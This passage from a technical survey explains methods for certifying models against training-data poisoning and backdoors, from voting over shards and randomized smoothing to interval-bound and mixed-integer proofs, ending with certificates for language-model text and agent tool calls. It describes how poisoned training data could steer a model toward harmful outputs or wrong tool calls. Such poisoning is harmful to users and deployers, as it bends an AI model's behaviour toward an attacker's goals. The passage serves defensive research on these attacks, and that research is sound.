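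When all N runs in the second batch agree, the lower bound on μ is α^(1/N), where α is the accepted chance of error. With α = 0.001, the bound is 0.933 for 100 unanimous runs and 0.993 for 1,000. At p = 0.99, these bounds give certified radii of 56 and 67, and the maximum possible is 68. If 9,500 of 10,000 runs agree, the bound is about 0.943 and the radius is 58, compared with 59 if μ were known to be 0.95.

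The same trained models can vote on every test input, so new predictions require no more training. To keep the chance that any of m certificates is wrong to at most α, one can allow each an error probability of α/m (the Bonferroni correction). This works even if the errors are correlated.

The correction reduces the radius only slightly. For 5,000 decisions and an overall α of 0.001, each decision gets an α of 0.0000002. A thousand unanimous runs then give a lower bound of 0.985 on μ, and the radius at p = 0.99 falls from 67 to 65.

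The certificate applies to the output that infinitely many runs would produce most often. Someone who repeats the sampling on an edited dataset may still have to abstain.

A general-purpose proof can certify a smaller radius than a direct count, as in the choice between models X and Y. Counting the 56 wins and 44 losses gives a radius of five. Random deletion, with a coin toss whenever the remaining questions are tied, gives a radius of 0 at p = 0.6, 1 at p = 0.9 and 4 at p = 0.99, even if μ is known exactly. The radius reaches five at p = 0.999, but then nine runs in ten contain no questions, μ is only 0.506, and confirming the radius by sampling would take more than four million runs. The deletion proof depends on the base procedure only through μ, so its radius doesn't reflect the fact that each question counts once.

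### Results on program files

Huang and colleagues tested the method on two collections of Windows programs. The table shows their results for one, Sleipnir2, next to the radius that perfect agreement would give. The edits change bytes in the file being examined, and the training data stay fixed.

| Deletion probability | Accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Radius with perfect agreement |
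|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 98.9% | None | None |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The median radius is at or near the ceiling in every row, so nearly all runs gave the same result for a typical file. The deletion probability limited the radius. On the other collection, VTFeed, accuracy fell from 98.9 percent without smoothing to 86.9 percent at 99 percent deletion.

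These classifiers can lose 99.5 percent of their input because program files are long; a file of 250,000 bytes still has about 1,250 left. But the same deletion rate would leave about 250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and the networks that Levine and Feizi trained on 200 images each were right only 35 percent of the time.

Huang and colleagues also lowered the threshold for declaring a file malicious below one half, since an attacker wants malware to pass as harmless and has little reason to attempt the reverse. At 99.5 percent deletion, this raised the median radius for the malicious class to as much as 582 bytes with no loss of accuracy. For files on which the runs nearly all agree, that radius implies a threshold of about 5 percent of the runs. The lower threshold also shrinks the radius for files that the classifier declares harmless.

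### Bagging compared with fixed shards

Bagging also trains each model on a random sample, but one of fixed size. Jia, Cao and Gong (2021) proved a certificate for bagging. Rose and Oprea (2026) explain in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* that the proof assumes a single altered example in a sample can determine the vote of the model trained on it.

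For substitutions, the reasoning is the same as for random deletion. If the attacker replaces m of the n examples, k random draws with replacement miss all m with probability (1 − m/n)^k. With 500 draws from 50,000 images and μ = 0.95, the certificate covers 59 substitutions, the same number as random deletion at p = 0.99. Insertions and deletions are harder because they change n and therefore the chance of drawing each of the other examples.

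Random samples can give a larger radius than fixed shards. Suppose models trained on random 1 percent samples split 61–30–9 between three classes, as the 100 shards did in the earlier example. For the shards, DPA certifies 15 insertions or deletions, or 7 substitutions. For the random samples, the deletion formulas give 19 insertions or deletions, or 11 substitutions, ignoring sampling error.

The gain is possible because the attacker can't choose which votes to change. An attacker who knows DPA's hash function can put every insertion in a shard that votes for A. With random deletion, an inserted example lands in 1 percent of the samples regardless of how they vote, so it can remove at most 1 percent of A's 61 points.

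In return, the certificate holds only with high confidence, and the vote needs many more models. DPA with 100 shards trains 100 networks on one copy of the dataset in total, while a thousand runs on 1 percent samples use ten times as much data.

### Random label flips

If the attacker can change only labels, the training runs can keep every example and randomise the labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues smooth training this way.

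Suppose there are two classes, each run flips each label with probability 0.4, and the attacker flips the label of one example. A run shows that example's original label with probability 0.6 before the attack and 0.4 after it. The worst base procedure therefore gives the leading output whenever it sees the original label. If the leading output has probability μ = 0.9 before the attack, runs that show the original label account for 0.6 of this, and the remaining 0.3 comes from three quarters of the runs that show the other label. After the attack, the leading output has probability 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.85.

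This calculation applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests. It finds the base procedure consistent with μ that the edit would harm most, so no certificate that uses only μ and the type of noise can be better. Huang and colleagues could not use the lemma for edit distance because the possible edited sequences were too complicated to compare, so their formula is valid but may understate the radius.

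Label noise damages training quickly because the learner has only the label to identify what an image shows. Noise added to the image itself leaves a lot of information about its subject. In experiments by Rose and Oprea, adding label noise improved on plain bagging only in tasks with two classes.

### Noise on images, and denoising

In a clean-label attack, the attacker makes invisible changes to correctly labelled training images so that the model misclassifies a particular test image. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, add Gaussian noise to every training image. Training on the noisy images would lower accuracy, so they remove the noise with a diffusion model, a generative network that turns noise into realistic images. They then train a classifier, and repeat the process to collect votes.

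The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and μ = 0.95, the radius is about 0.41. It limits the total size of the attacker's changes over the whole training set, not the number of edits, so replacing a single image would usually exceed it.

Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers on one graphics processor in 1.7 days, at 15 seconds each. Accuracy without an attack ranged from 92 percent with the least noise to 58 percent with the most. Because the noise and the cleaning come before training, developers can use any learning algorithm, including one that starts from a pretrained model.

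In tests against known attacks, even a single model trained on cleaned images was often a sufficient defense. At a noise level of 0.1, one attack's success rate fell from 100 percent on undefended models to 4 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the certificate does not apply to a single model because it covers only the result of the vote.

### From privacy to certificates

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the output of a randomised procedure, so that the output reveals little about that person. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set B of outputs,

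P(M(D) is in B) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in B) + δ.

The same limit gives a certificate against edits. In the simple case δ = 0, one edit multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε, and r edits multiply it by at most e^(rε). If μ = 0.95, the rival outputs have total probability 0.05. With ε = 0.1, that total stays below half for up to 23 edits, so the certified radius is 23.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) used this property to limit the effect of poisoning on a learner's overall accuracy. If a private learner with ε = 0.1 is wrong 5 percent of the time on average, ten edits can raise that average error rate to at most 13.6 percent. Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to single predictions.

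DP-SGD is the usual method for training neural networks privately. At each step, it takes a random batch of examples and computes each one's gradient, the direction in which that example would move the network's weights. It shortens any gradient above a fixed length, sums the gradients, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. Because the randomness is in the training algorithm, the dataset stays intact and each model can learn from all of it.

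Turning the privacy of a whole training run into a good certificate is difficult because a single pair (ε, δ) summarizes privacy crudely and privacy losses build up over thousands of steps. In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) replace the single pair with a complete description of the privacy.

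An observer sees one result of the training run and has to guess whether the data were D or D′. For each rate α of false alarms (guessing D′ when the data were D), let f(α) be the lowest possible rate of missing D′. A classifier's prediction can serve as the guess if the leading class is read as D and any other class as D′. Its false-alarm rate is 1 − μ, and its miss rate is the leading class's probability on D′. That probability must therefore be at least f(1 − μ), so the prediction is safe if f(1 − μ) is more than half.

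The curve f is the "primal" view in the title. The "dual" view, called the privacy profile, describes the same curve by its tangent lines, which is equivalent to giving the smallest valid δ for every ε. The privacy profile is much easier to combine numerically over many steps, and it also works when the steps use different kinds of randomness.

Saxena and colleagues tested DP-SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against an attacker who can add or remove up to R training examples. They ran it for eight passes over the data, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of a million images. The certificates do not cover edits to ImageNet because they treat that earlier training as fixed. They froze the constants that the network uses to rescale its internal values, because computing them from each batch would have let one example affect how the network processed the others.

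They found that, in their settings, each step acts almost like plain Gaussian noise of a known size. Under this approximation, one edit shifts the outcome of the whole CIFAR-10 run by about 0.048 standard deviations, and an output with μ = 0.95 is safe against about 34 edits. A 95-to-5 vote of 100 shards would be safe against at least 44 edits. The two methods won't generally produce the same level of agreement, so this compares only the proofs.

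The paper plots its certified accuracies as curves and gives no table of values. Its method certifies more than the one by Liu and colleagues, whose proof Saxena and colleagues also had to correct. The older proof assumed that r edits could move the sum of the gradients no further than one edit could. They can move it up to r times as far, so the proof did not support the radii it gave.

Certification requires many separately trained models, because μ is a probability over training runs. It also requires a separate calculation for each of the R + 1 ways to split R edits into additions and removals. More passes over the data weaken the certificate, because the altered examples can influence the weights again on each pass.

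### Certifying training data and the test input together

DPA's certificate covers a backdoor only if the trigger does not already fool networks trained on clean data. A joint certificate removes that condition for small triggers by covering up to R training edits together with any change to the test input up to a stated size.

Saxena and colleagues derive one for DPA with N shards. Each vote comes from a network chosen at random, applied to a test image with random noise. Let f_b be the curve for the test-time noise alone. The curve for both together is

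f(α) = (1 − R/N) × f_b(α / (1 − R/N)).

For example, suppose the leading class has 90 percent of the votes with N = 100. Ten insertions alone could reduce this to 80 percent. A trigger half as large as the standard deviation of the noise could alone reduce it to 78 percent. The formula gives 69 percent for the two together, so the prediction is still safe.

The theorem counts a substitution as one change, but when a hash of each example's content determines its shard, a safe calculation has to count each substitution as two.

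The researchers tested joint certificates with both DPA and DP-SGD. They also considered an attacker who makes small changes to the test image and up to R training images.

### Combining random samples with noise

Rose and Oprea's framework sets four separate limits on the attacker: the number of training examples altered, the change to each example's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. The attacker can replace examples but cannot insert or delete them. The learner draws a random sample, then adds noise to the sample's features and labels and to the test input.

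Their proofs use f-divergences to measure the distance between the distributions of random training samples from D and from D′. One of these divergences contains the same information as the privacy profile. The simplest is total variation, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. If the total variation is τ, the leading output's probability can fall by at most τ.

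For bagging with Gaussian noise, suppose the attacker alters m of n images, each by a distance of at most d. A sample of k draws contains s altered images with a probability that follows the binomial distribution. Noise of standard deviation σ then hides part of the difference, which leaves

τ = Σ P(s) × (2Φ(d√s / 2σ) − 1).

If each sample is 500 draws from 50,000 images, 100 of which are altered, 63 percent of samples contain an altered image. Plain bagging counts all of these samples as lost, so even μ = 0.95 gives no certificate. With added noise and d equal to σ, τ is only 0.29. The output then keeps at least 66 percent and is certified, provided that μ is still 0.95 when the models train on noisy images.

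The advantage disappears once the changes are much larger than the noise. On MNIST with σ = 0.5, Rose and Oprea certified far more altered images than plain bagging when each image could change by a distance of 1, but nearly the same number when the distance was 2. For one altered image in a sample, the term in the sum is 0.68 at distance 1 and 0.95 at distance 2. A value of 1 would mean that the noise did not mask the change at all.

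The experiments used 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, with α set to 0.001. They compared the new method with that of Weber and colleagues, which adds noise to the whole training set without sampling. In a backdoor test on handwritten ones and sevens, the attacker could change the test image and each altered training image by a distance of 1. Weber's method certified nothing useful once the attacker could alter more than 0.5 percent of the training images. The new method kept certified accuracy above 45 percent when the attacker could alter 2 percent, or about 260 images. In a separate test where the attacker could also change labels, adding heavy noise to both features and labels gave some certificates for alterations to up to 3.5 percent of the training data.

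Most of the improvement comes from the sampling. A small random sample contains only a few of the altered images, so the learner needs much less noise to hide them than if it kept the whole training set.

Without an attack, plain bagging was always more accurate than bagging with noise. Rose and Oprea conclude that smaller samples and no feature noise work better when the attacker can make large changes to each image. They do not have a general rule for choosing between the two and describe the tradeoff as poorly understood.

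## Proofs from following the training computation

Voting and smoothing both replace the original learner with a collection of models, so they don't help a bank that has already trained one model and wants to certify that model's decisions. The bank needs to know which models its training procedure could have produced from any dataset within the edit budget. If all of them produce the same decision for an applicant, that decision is certified.

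The methods in this section run the training once, with ranges in place of exact numbers, because training on every permitted dataset would take far too long. For example, a count becomes "between 5 and 7", and a weight becomes "between 0.31 and 0.34". Each range has to contain every value that a permitted dataset could produce. It may also contain values that no permitted dataset produces, which weakens the proof but doesn't invalidate it. Computer scientists call this abstract interpretation and also use it to check ordinary programs.

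### One run for every decision tree

Drews and colleagues applied the idea to decision trees. A tree learner picks the yes-or-no question that best separates the classes, splits the training examples by their answers, and repeats this on each part. To classify a new input, the tree uses the input's answers to these questions to match it to a final group of training examples, then predicts the most common class in that group.

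In the paper's toy dataset, each of the 13 points has a number and a colour. The best question for splitting them is whether the number is at most 10. The answer is yes for nine points (seven white and two black) and no for the other four, which are all black. A new point with the value 5 falls in the "yes" group, which is mostly white, so the tree classifies it as white.

Now suppose that up to two points may be missing. Whichever points are missing, no other question is better than the one about 10. White's share of the "yes" group is lowest when two white points are missing, which leaves five out of seven. White therefore keeps its majority in that group on all 92 possible datasets.

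This reasoning needs only counts, so the tool can represent all 92 datasets by the 13 points and the number 2. At each split, it keeps the points on the test input's side and still allows for up to two of them to be missing. It never builds the rest of the tree, because only the splits on the test input's path can affect its classification.

The proof gets weaker when the missing points could change which question the learner picks. The tool computes a range of scores for each question and keeps every question that could score best. Two of these questions may send the test input into different groups. The quickest way to continue is to merge the groups and raise the number of missing points until the merged set covers both cases. In one of the paper's examples, the tool starts with nine points, one of which may be missing. After a split and a merge, five of the same nine points may be missing.

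The tool can also follow each group separately instead of merging them, which is more precise but takes more time and memory. Drews and colleagues compared the two options on black-and-white images of handwritten ones and sevens, with three levels of questions and up to 64 deletions. Following the groups separately proved 52 of 100 test predictions robust and took an average of 32 seconds and 1,650 megabytes. Merging proved only 15 robust but took 0.7 seconds and 150 megabytes.

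For one picture of a seven from the MNIST-1-7 dataset, the tool proved in 90 seconds that deleting up to 192 of the 13,007 training images (1.5 percent) would not change the classification. This proof covers about 10⁴³² possible datasets. With greyscale images and two levels of questions, the trees were 97.6 percent accurate, and the tool proved 38 of 100 predictions robust to 64 deletions. These proofs took about 800 seconds each on average.

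Running time rises steeply with the depth of the tree. For black-and-white images and 64 deletions, the average time was 0.5 seconds with two levels of questions, 32 seconds with three and 933 seconds with four. For greyscale images and three levels, every attempt hit the one-hour limit, even when deletions were limited to 0.05 percent of the training set. Greyscale images allow many more questions, because a threshold can fall between any two neighbouring brightness values, and deletions change which values are neighbours.

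On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, the tool proved very little about trees with a single question, because their predictions really were fragile. One of the tree's two final groups was evenly split between two species, so deleting one training example could change the prediction for every flower in that group. With a second question, the tree could divide the group further, and its predictions became more stable.

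### Abstract Gradient Training

Training a neural network adjusts thousands of parameters over many steps, and each adjustment depends on the earlier ones. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) keep an interval for each parameter and update it at every step. They call the method Abstract Gradient Training.

In ordinary training, each step computes a gradient for every example in a batch and moves each parameter against the average:

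new value = old value − α × mean gradient,

where α is the learning rate. Abstract Gradient Training follows the same calculation with bounds:

1. All the intervals start with zero width, because every run starts from the same weights.
2. For each example in the batch, the method finds a lower and an upper bound on the gradient for any parameters inside the current intervals. It does this one operation at a time. For instance, a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 multiplied by an input of 2 gives a value between 1.8 and 2.2. The method carries such ranges forward through the network and then back through the gradient calculation.
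3. The method then allows for n replaced examples in the batch. To find the highest possible mean gradient, it drops the n examples with the lowest gradients and adds n examples with the highest gradient allowed. It finds the lowest possible mean in the same way.
4. The lowest new value of a parameter is its lowest old value minus α times the highest mean gradient. The highest new value is its highest old value minus α times the lowest mean gradient.
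5. After the last step, the method computes the range of scores that the network could give each class for a test input. If the lowest score for one class is above the highest score for every other class, no permitted edit can change the prediction.

The third step needs a limit on the gradient of a new example, which an attacker could otherwise make arbitrarily large. Training therefore has to clip every gradient to a range from −κ to κ, and the certificate applies only to models trained this way. Deletions and small changes to existing examples don't require clipping, so certifying against those edits doesn't change the learner.

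With clipping, the highest possible mean gradient in a batch of b examples is

(sum of the b − n largest upper bounds + nκ) / b.

For example, suppose training clips gradients to between −1 and 1, and each batch of 100 contains up to two replaced examples. At worst, each replacement turns a gradient of −1 into a gradient of 1. Two replacements then change the sum by 4 and the mean by 0.04. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step can shift a parameter by 0.004, and fifty steps can shift it by 0.2 in either direction.

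### Why the intervals grow too wide

The figure of 0.2 leaves out the effect of the changed parameters on later gradients. Suppose a model has a single parameter, and its mean gradient rises by 0.5 for every unit that the parameter rises. If the parameter may be off by w in either direction, the gradient may be off by another 0.5w. One step therefore takes the possible error from w to

w + 0.1 × (0.5w + 0.04) = 1.05w + 0.004.

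After fifty steps, the bound is about 0.84 instead of 0.2.

In the actual training run, the same effect reduces the error. A parameter that is too high has a higher gradient, so the next step pulls it back. Each step takes the true error from w to at most 0.95w + 0.004, so the error is at most about 0.074 after fifty steps and never exceeds 0.08. Interval arithmetic doesn't capture this because it pairs the highest old value with the lowest gradient, which in this model occurs only when the parameter is low.

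The method also picks the worst examples separately for each parameter, whereas a real attacker has to use the same examples for all of them. It allows n replacements in every batch, so if n is two and the fifty batches make up one pass over 5,000 examples, the calculation allows for 100 replacements. The certificate still covers only two in the whole dataset, because an attacker could put both in the same batch. In one pass, two replacements could directly shift the parameter by only 0.004 in total, whereas the method allows for 0.2.

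Sosnin and colleagues suggest a probabilistic guarantee with a larger budget against a weaker attacker who can't control the batches. If ten replaced examples fall at random among the fifty batches, the chance that any batch gets more than two is below 5 percent, so the same bound covers ten replacements with a probability of at least 95 percent.

The proof also assumes that the training examples stay in the same order, with each replacement in the position of the example it replaces. It does not cover a procedure that reshuffles the whole dataset after an edit.

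### Certified results for trained networks

The bounds are tighter when batches are large and training is short. Two replacements affect a batch of 10,000 much less than a batch of 100, and errors build up less over fewer steps. In tests on household electricity data, Sosnin and colleagues found that the bounds were looser for wider or deeper networks and loosened faster at higher learning rates.

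Two of their tests therefore start from a trained network and adjust only its last layers. The first used a small network that distinguishes normal from diseased retinas. The researchers trained it without scans of drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, and then fine-tuned it on batches of 6,000 scans. Half of each batch showed drusen, and an attacker might have mislabelled some of these.

With fewer than about 600 mislabelled scans per batch, or 20 percent of the drusen scans, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before fine-tuning. The new data were therefore certain to help, even if some labels were wrong. The guarantee was weaker when the attacker could alter the images. Changes of more than 0.02 in each pixel of about 500 scans lowered the guaranteed accuracy below the original level.

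The second test used PilotNet, a network that predicts steering angles from a car's camera images. The researchers fine-tuned it on video with difficult lighting and bounded how large the error in its steering angles could get if an attacker shifted some of the training labels. In one case, the attacker could change 300 labels in each batch by up to 0.01.

On handwritten digits with flipped labels, Abstract Gradient Training never did better than DPA, and it outperformed the label-flipping method of Rosenfeld and colleagues only when the number of flips was small. But the DPA result came from 3,000 networks, while Abstract Gradient Training needs a single training run and some extra calculation.

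| Task | Time per step, ordinary training | Time per step, with bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 0.12 s | 0.25 s |
| Handwritten digits | 1.1 s | 1.6 s |
| Retinal scans | 0.10 s | 0.96 s |
| Steering angles | 42 s | 53 s |

Sosnin and colleagues say their method typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. This is true for the digits and the steering angles, but the retinal scans took nearly ten times as long. The method also gives weaker guarantees for problems with many classes, because its ranges for the usual multi-class loss function are especially loose.

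### Exact bounds for each step

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) gets tighter bounds by using an optimisation solver for each training step. It illustrates the problem with a tiny network that has two inputs, each between 0 and 2. The first unit adds the inputs. The second unit computes the first input minus the second input and sets negative results to zero. The output is the second unit's value minus the first unit's.

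Interval arithmetic puts the sum between 0 and 4 and the difference between 0 and 2, which gives a range of −4 to 2 for the output, although the true maximum is 0. An output of 2 would require two inputs that differ by 2 and add up to 0, which is impossible when neither can be negative.

The solver finds the true maximum because it treats the whole calculation as a set of equations with shared unknowns. Some equations multiply two unknowns, such as a weight and a unit's value, and setting negative values to zero requires a yes-or-no variable for each unit. This makes the problem a mixed-integer bilinear program.

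For each parameter, the solver finds the lowest and highest possible values after the step. The method starts the next step from these intervals alone, so it loses any relationship between parameters, but each step on its own is exact. Because the equations contain both the old parameter and its gradient, the intervals can shrink as well as grow. In the one-parameter example above, the bound after fifty steps would be 0.074 instead of 0.84.

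Lorenz and colleagues tested MIBP-Cert on a standard toy problem with two classes of points in interlocking half circles. When an attacker could shift the coordinates of the training points by up to 0.001, MIBP-Cert and two interval-based methods, Abstract Gradient Training and the group's earlier tool FullCert, all had a certified accuracy of about 82 percent. For shifts of up to 0.01, MIBP-Cert had 81.4 percent, FullCert had 71.5 percent, and Abstract Gradient Training had 69.0 percent. On breast cancer data with a two-layer network, MIBP-Cert had a certified accuracy of 51 percent for shifts of up to 0.01, and FullCert had 38 percent.

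These budgets limit the size of the changes, not the number of edits. The method can also handle a limit on the number of changed examples, but only if training uses the whole dataset as a single batch.

The equations can also describe errors that no attacker caused. Lorenz and colleagues used a health survey of 714 people over 50, some of whom had not answered the questions about mental health. For 98.6 percent of the test predictions, no possible set of answers to those questions would have changed the result. The researchers then supposed that anyone who reported better than the lowest level of mental health might have overstated it by one level. In that case, 91.5 percent of the predictions were certain to stay the same. The model was right only 56.3 percent of the time, so many of these stable predictions were wrong.

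The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the solver has to find a minimum and a maximum for every parameter at every step. Training a network with 10,000 parameters for fifty steps means solving a million optimisation problems. Each problem can also be hard, because the solver may have to try many combinations of its yes-or-no variables. The table shows how many branches of the search the solver explored in the first two training steps.

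| Batch size | Shifts of up to 0.01 | Shifts of up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 36 |
| 100 | 116 | 174,552 |

### Exact certification of a whole training run

MIBP-Cert still loses information between steps because it reduces everything to one interval per parameter. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* avoids this by putting the edits, the entire training run and the test into a single optimisation problem.

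The solver searches for the most damaging edits and computes an upper limit on the damage that any permitted edits could do. When the damage from the edits it has found equals the upper limit, those edits are the worst possible attack, and no better certificate exists. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

The number of yes-or-no variables grows with the number of units, the batch size and the number of steps. A network with 100 units that trains for 50 steps on batches of 100 would need about half a million variables. The experiments therefore used models with a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. The solver had one hour and eight processor threads for each problem.

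On 100 points in interlocking half circles, the solver found the exact worst case for up to five label flips. For six or more, it ran out of time and gave only an upper limit on the damage. A model this small can also be retrained on every possible set of flips when the budget is low. There are about 4.1 million ways to flip up to four of 100 labels, and the researchers' own search routine can find the worst case for budgets of about this size by trying them all. The solver therefore gets only slightly further than brute force on this problem.

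The exact answers show what the worst attacks look like. In one test, a linear model learned to predict diabetes progression from 320 patient records. The attacker could shift the labels of 50 patients by up to 0.5 and wanted to keep the training loss as high as possible. The best attack made the loss swing up and down instead of settling.

Existing approximate methods certified nothing in any of these experiments. The paper attributes this to the small datasets. With eight replacements in a batch of 20 and gradients clipped to between −1 and 1, an attacker could shift the mean gradient by 0.8, compared with 0.04 in the earlier example.

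Sosnin and colleagues describe several compromises between intervals and an exact solution. One is to solve for a few recent steps together and move this window forward as training proceeds. Another is to let the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easier but lets the attacker partly edit more than n examples, as long as the fractions add up to n.

### How hard an exact answer is

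Faster solvers will let these methods handle more cases, but some will probably remain too hard. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that finding the smallest number of label changes that alters a prediction is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every instance of such a problem quickly, so the paper computes lower and upper bounds on the number instead.

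For neural networks, Lorenz and colleagues cite a result that computing tight bounds on the trained model is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and so probably harder still. These results are about the worst case, so particular datasets may be easy. For example, choosing between models X and Y required only a count.

Exact answers are also possible for an idealised network. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues computed them for label flips in graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. They used the same infinite-width simplification as Mohgaonkar and colleagues, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* points out that the guarantee may therefore not be exact for the network someone actually trains.

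### Barrier certificates from sampled training runs

A barrier certificate is a tool from control theory for proving that a system never reaches an unsafe state. Here the state is the network's current parameters, and an unsafe state might be one in which the network's accuracy is too low. The certificate is a function of the parameters that is negative at their starting values and positive at every unsafe state. If no training step on permitted data can take the function from negative to positive, training never reaches an unsafe state.

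Proving this last condition for every permitted dataset would require bounds like the ones above. Researchers can instead use a second neural network as the barrier and fit it to training runs on a sample of edited datasets, which gives a statistical guarantee. For example, if 1,000 new training runs on randomly edited datasets all stay on the safe side of the barrier, we can be 99.9 percent confident that at least 99.3 percent of runs on datasets drawn in the same way would do the same.

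If only a few of the 10⁴³² datasets in the decision-tree example were harmful, a random sample would almost certainly miss them, but an attacker could deliberately choose one. Smoothing avoids this problem because it samples the defender's random choices, not the attacker's edits.

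## Experiments on language models: certifying generated text and tool calls

The certificates described so far each protect a single decision, such as the class of an image or the choice between two models. A language model writes text by making a long series of decisions, picking each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of about 50,000. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended voting over shards to language models.

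Suppose that 100 networks, each trained on its own shard, vote on the next token. The vote-margin proof covers this vote, but only for the text that the networks have read so far. For example, they choose the tenth token after reading the first nine. If an attacker can change the third token, the networks choose the tenth after reading a different text, so the original margin no longer applies.

Text also differs from class labels in that most changes to it are harmless. If a model advises a user to clean a surface with diluted bleach, it makes no difference whether the answer begins with "You" or "To". If a certificate counts every change of wording as a successful attack, its radius will be small even for an answer that is hard to make dangerous.

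### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker define two guarantees. A response is stable at budget k if no training set within k insertions or deletions of the original changes any of its tokens. It is valid at budget k if no such training set makes the model produce an output from a predefined list of harmful ones.

Stability suits a laboratory instruction to add 2.3 grams of a chemical, where changing a single digit matters, while validity suits cleaning advice, where the main concern is the model telling someone to mix bleach with ammonia.

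Validity is usually easier to prove, because the attacker must cause one particular output, not just any change. But the certificate covers only the exact strings on the list. A model certified never to write "mix bleach with ammonia" might still write "combine ammonia and bleach".

### Targeted Partition Aggregation

The algorithm for validity, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), computes how many votes an attacker must move to make a specific output win. Like Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), it assumes that one edit can control a shard's vote.

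The earlier vote of 61 for A, 30 for B and 9 for C is stable against 15 edits, because moving 16 votes from A to B makes B win. If only C is harmful, the attacker must move more votes. Moving 26 from A to C ties them at 35, and moving 27 makes C win by 36 to 34. The response is therefore valid against 25 edits, or 26 if C would lose a tie.

The calculation needs another step when two harmless tokens are popular. Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 45 and the harmful token C has 5. Moving 23 votes from A to C puts C ahead of A but leaves it behind B. The attack with the fewest edits first moves five votes from A to C, so that A and B are tied, and then takes votes equally from both. After 29 moves, A and B have 33 votes each and C has 34. The full calculation therefore certifies 28 edits, while comparing C with A alone would certify only 22.

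The preprint's general formula gives neither 26 nor 27 for the 61–30–9 vote. This looks like a misprint, but anyone reusing the method should work from the definition.

### From one token to many prompts

The sequential version certifies several tokens in a row. All the networks vote on the first token, add the winner to the text, and then vote on the second. Suppose the first three tokens have radii of 12, 9 and 15. Nine edits can't change the first token, so the networks receive the same text as before when they vote on the second. The second token's certificate therefore applies, and the same reasoning covers the third. The three tokens together are stable against nine edits, the smallest of the three radii.

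For a harmful phrase, Ghitu and Wicker give the networks the beginning of the phrase and calculate how many edits would make them continue it. They again take the smallest radius, which is more cautious than necessary. An attacker who wants the whole phrase has to win the vote on every token in it, so the largest radius would also be a valid certificate.

Sequential voting is slow because every network has to wait for the result of each vote. In the phrase-level version, each network generates several tokens on its own, and the networks then vote on whole phrases. Long phrases can split the vote, since two networks may give the same answer in different words.

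In tests, five-token phrases had validity guarantees similar to those for single tokens and took about a fifth of the computation. Phrases later in a response were more stable than early ones because the networks tended to give the same stock refusal. The learner that always answers "negative" is stable in the same way.

The multi-turn version relies on the attacker having one budget of dataset edits for the whole conversation. A user who gets a dangerous answer may ask "Are you sure?", so Ghitu and Wicker count the attack as successful only if the next answer is also harmful. They compute a collective certificate, using a mixed-integer program to find the set of edited shards that would produce the harmful output on the most prompts.

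This collective certificate differs from those for classifiers in its test for each prompt, which uses TPA's count of the votes required for the harmful output. The experiments applied the program to batches of 100 prompts. In a real conversation, a change to the first answer would also change the input to the networks for the second.

### Tool calls

The largest experiment was on agents, language models that can operate other software. An attacker who can change which tool an agent calls could do real harm, for example by making an agent with access to a bank's systems transfer money.

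Ghitu and Wicker used Toucan, a collection of examples of agents using tools. They kept 50,000 examples involving the 150 most common tools and split them into 500 shards of 100. On each shard they fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. The list of harmful outputs contained every valid tool call except the one that won the vote.

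The median certified radius was 249 insertions or deletions, or 0.5 percent of the training set. This also covers 124 replacements. 249 is the most that a vote of 500 networks can certify, so nearly all the networks must have agreed on at least half of the test prompts.

The vote chose the correct tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the original model without fine-tuning.

Running all 500 networks in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running them in parallel could bring the time back to 0.3 seconds, but would still take 500 times as much computation as the original model.

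Ghitu and Wicker also tried fine-tuning only the last three of the model's 16 layers. The first 13 layers are then identical in all 500 networks and need to run only once for each input, which reduces the number of layers computed per input from 8,000 to 1,513.

| Training | Correct tool | Median certified radius | Time per response, one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40% | None | 0.3 s |
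| All layers | 67% | 249 (0.5% of the data) | 150 s |
| Last three layers | 54% | 163 (0.33% of the data) | About 25 s |

Partial fine-tuning was up to 5.9 times faster, but lost about half of the gain in accuracy and a third of the radius.

These certificates cover only post-training, the training that follows pretraining on a large body of text. All 500 networks start from the same pretrained weights, so an attacker who poisoned the pretraining text could influence all of them at once. The number of poisoned documents needed may hardly grow with model size. Certifying pretraining in the same way would require pretraining a separate model on each shard.

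### Preference training

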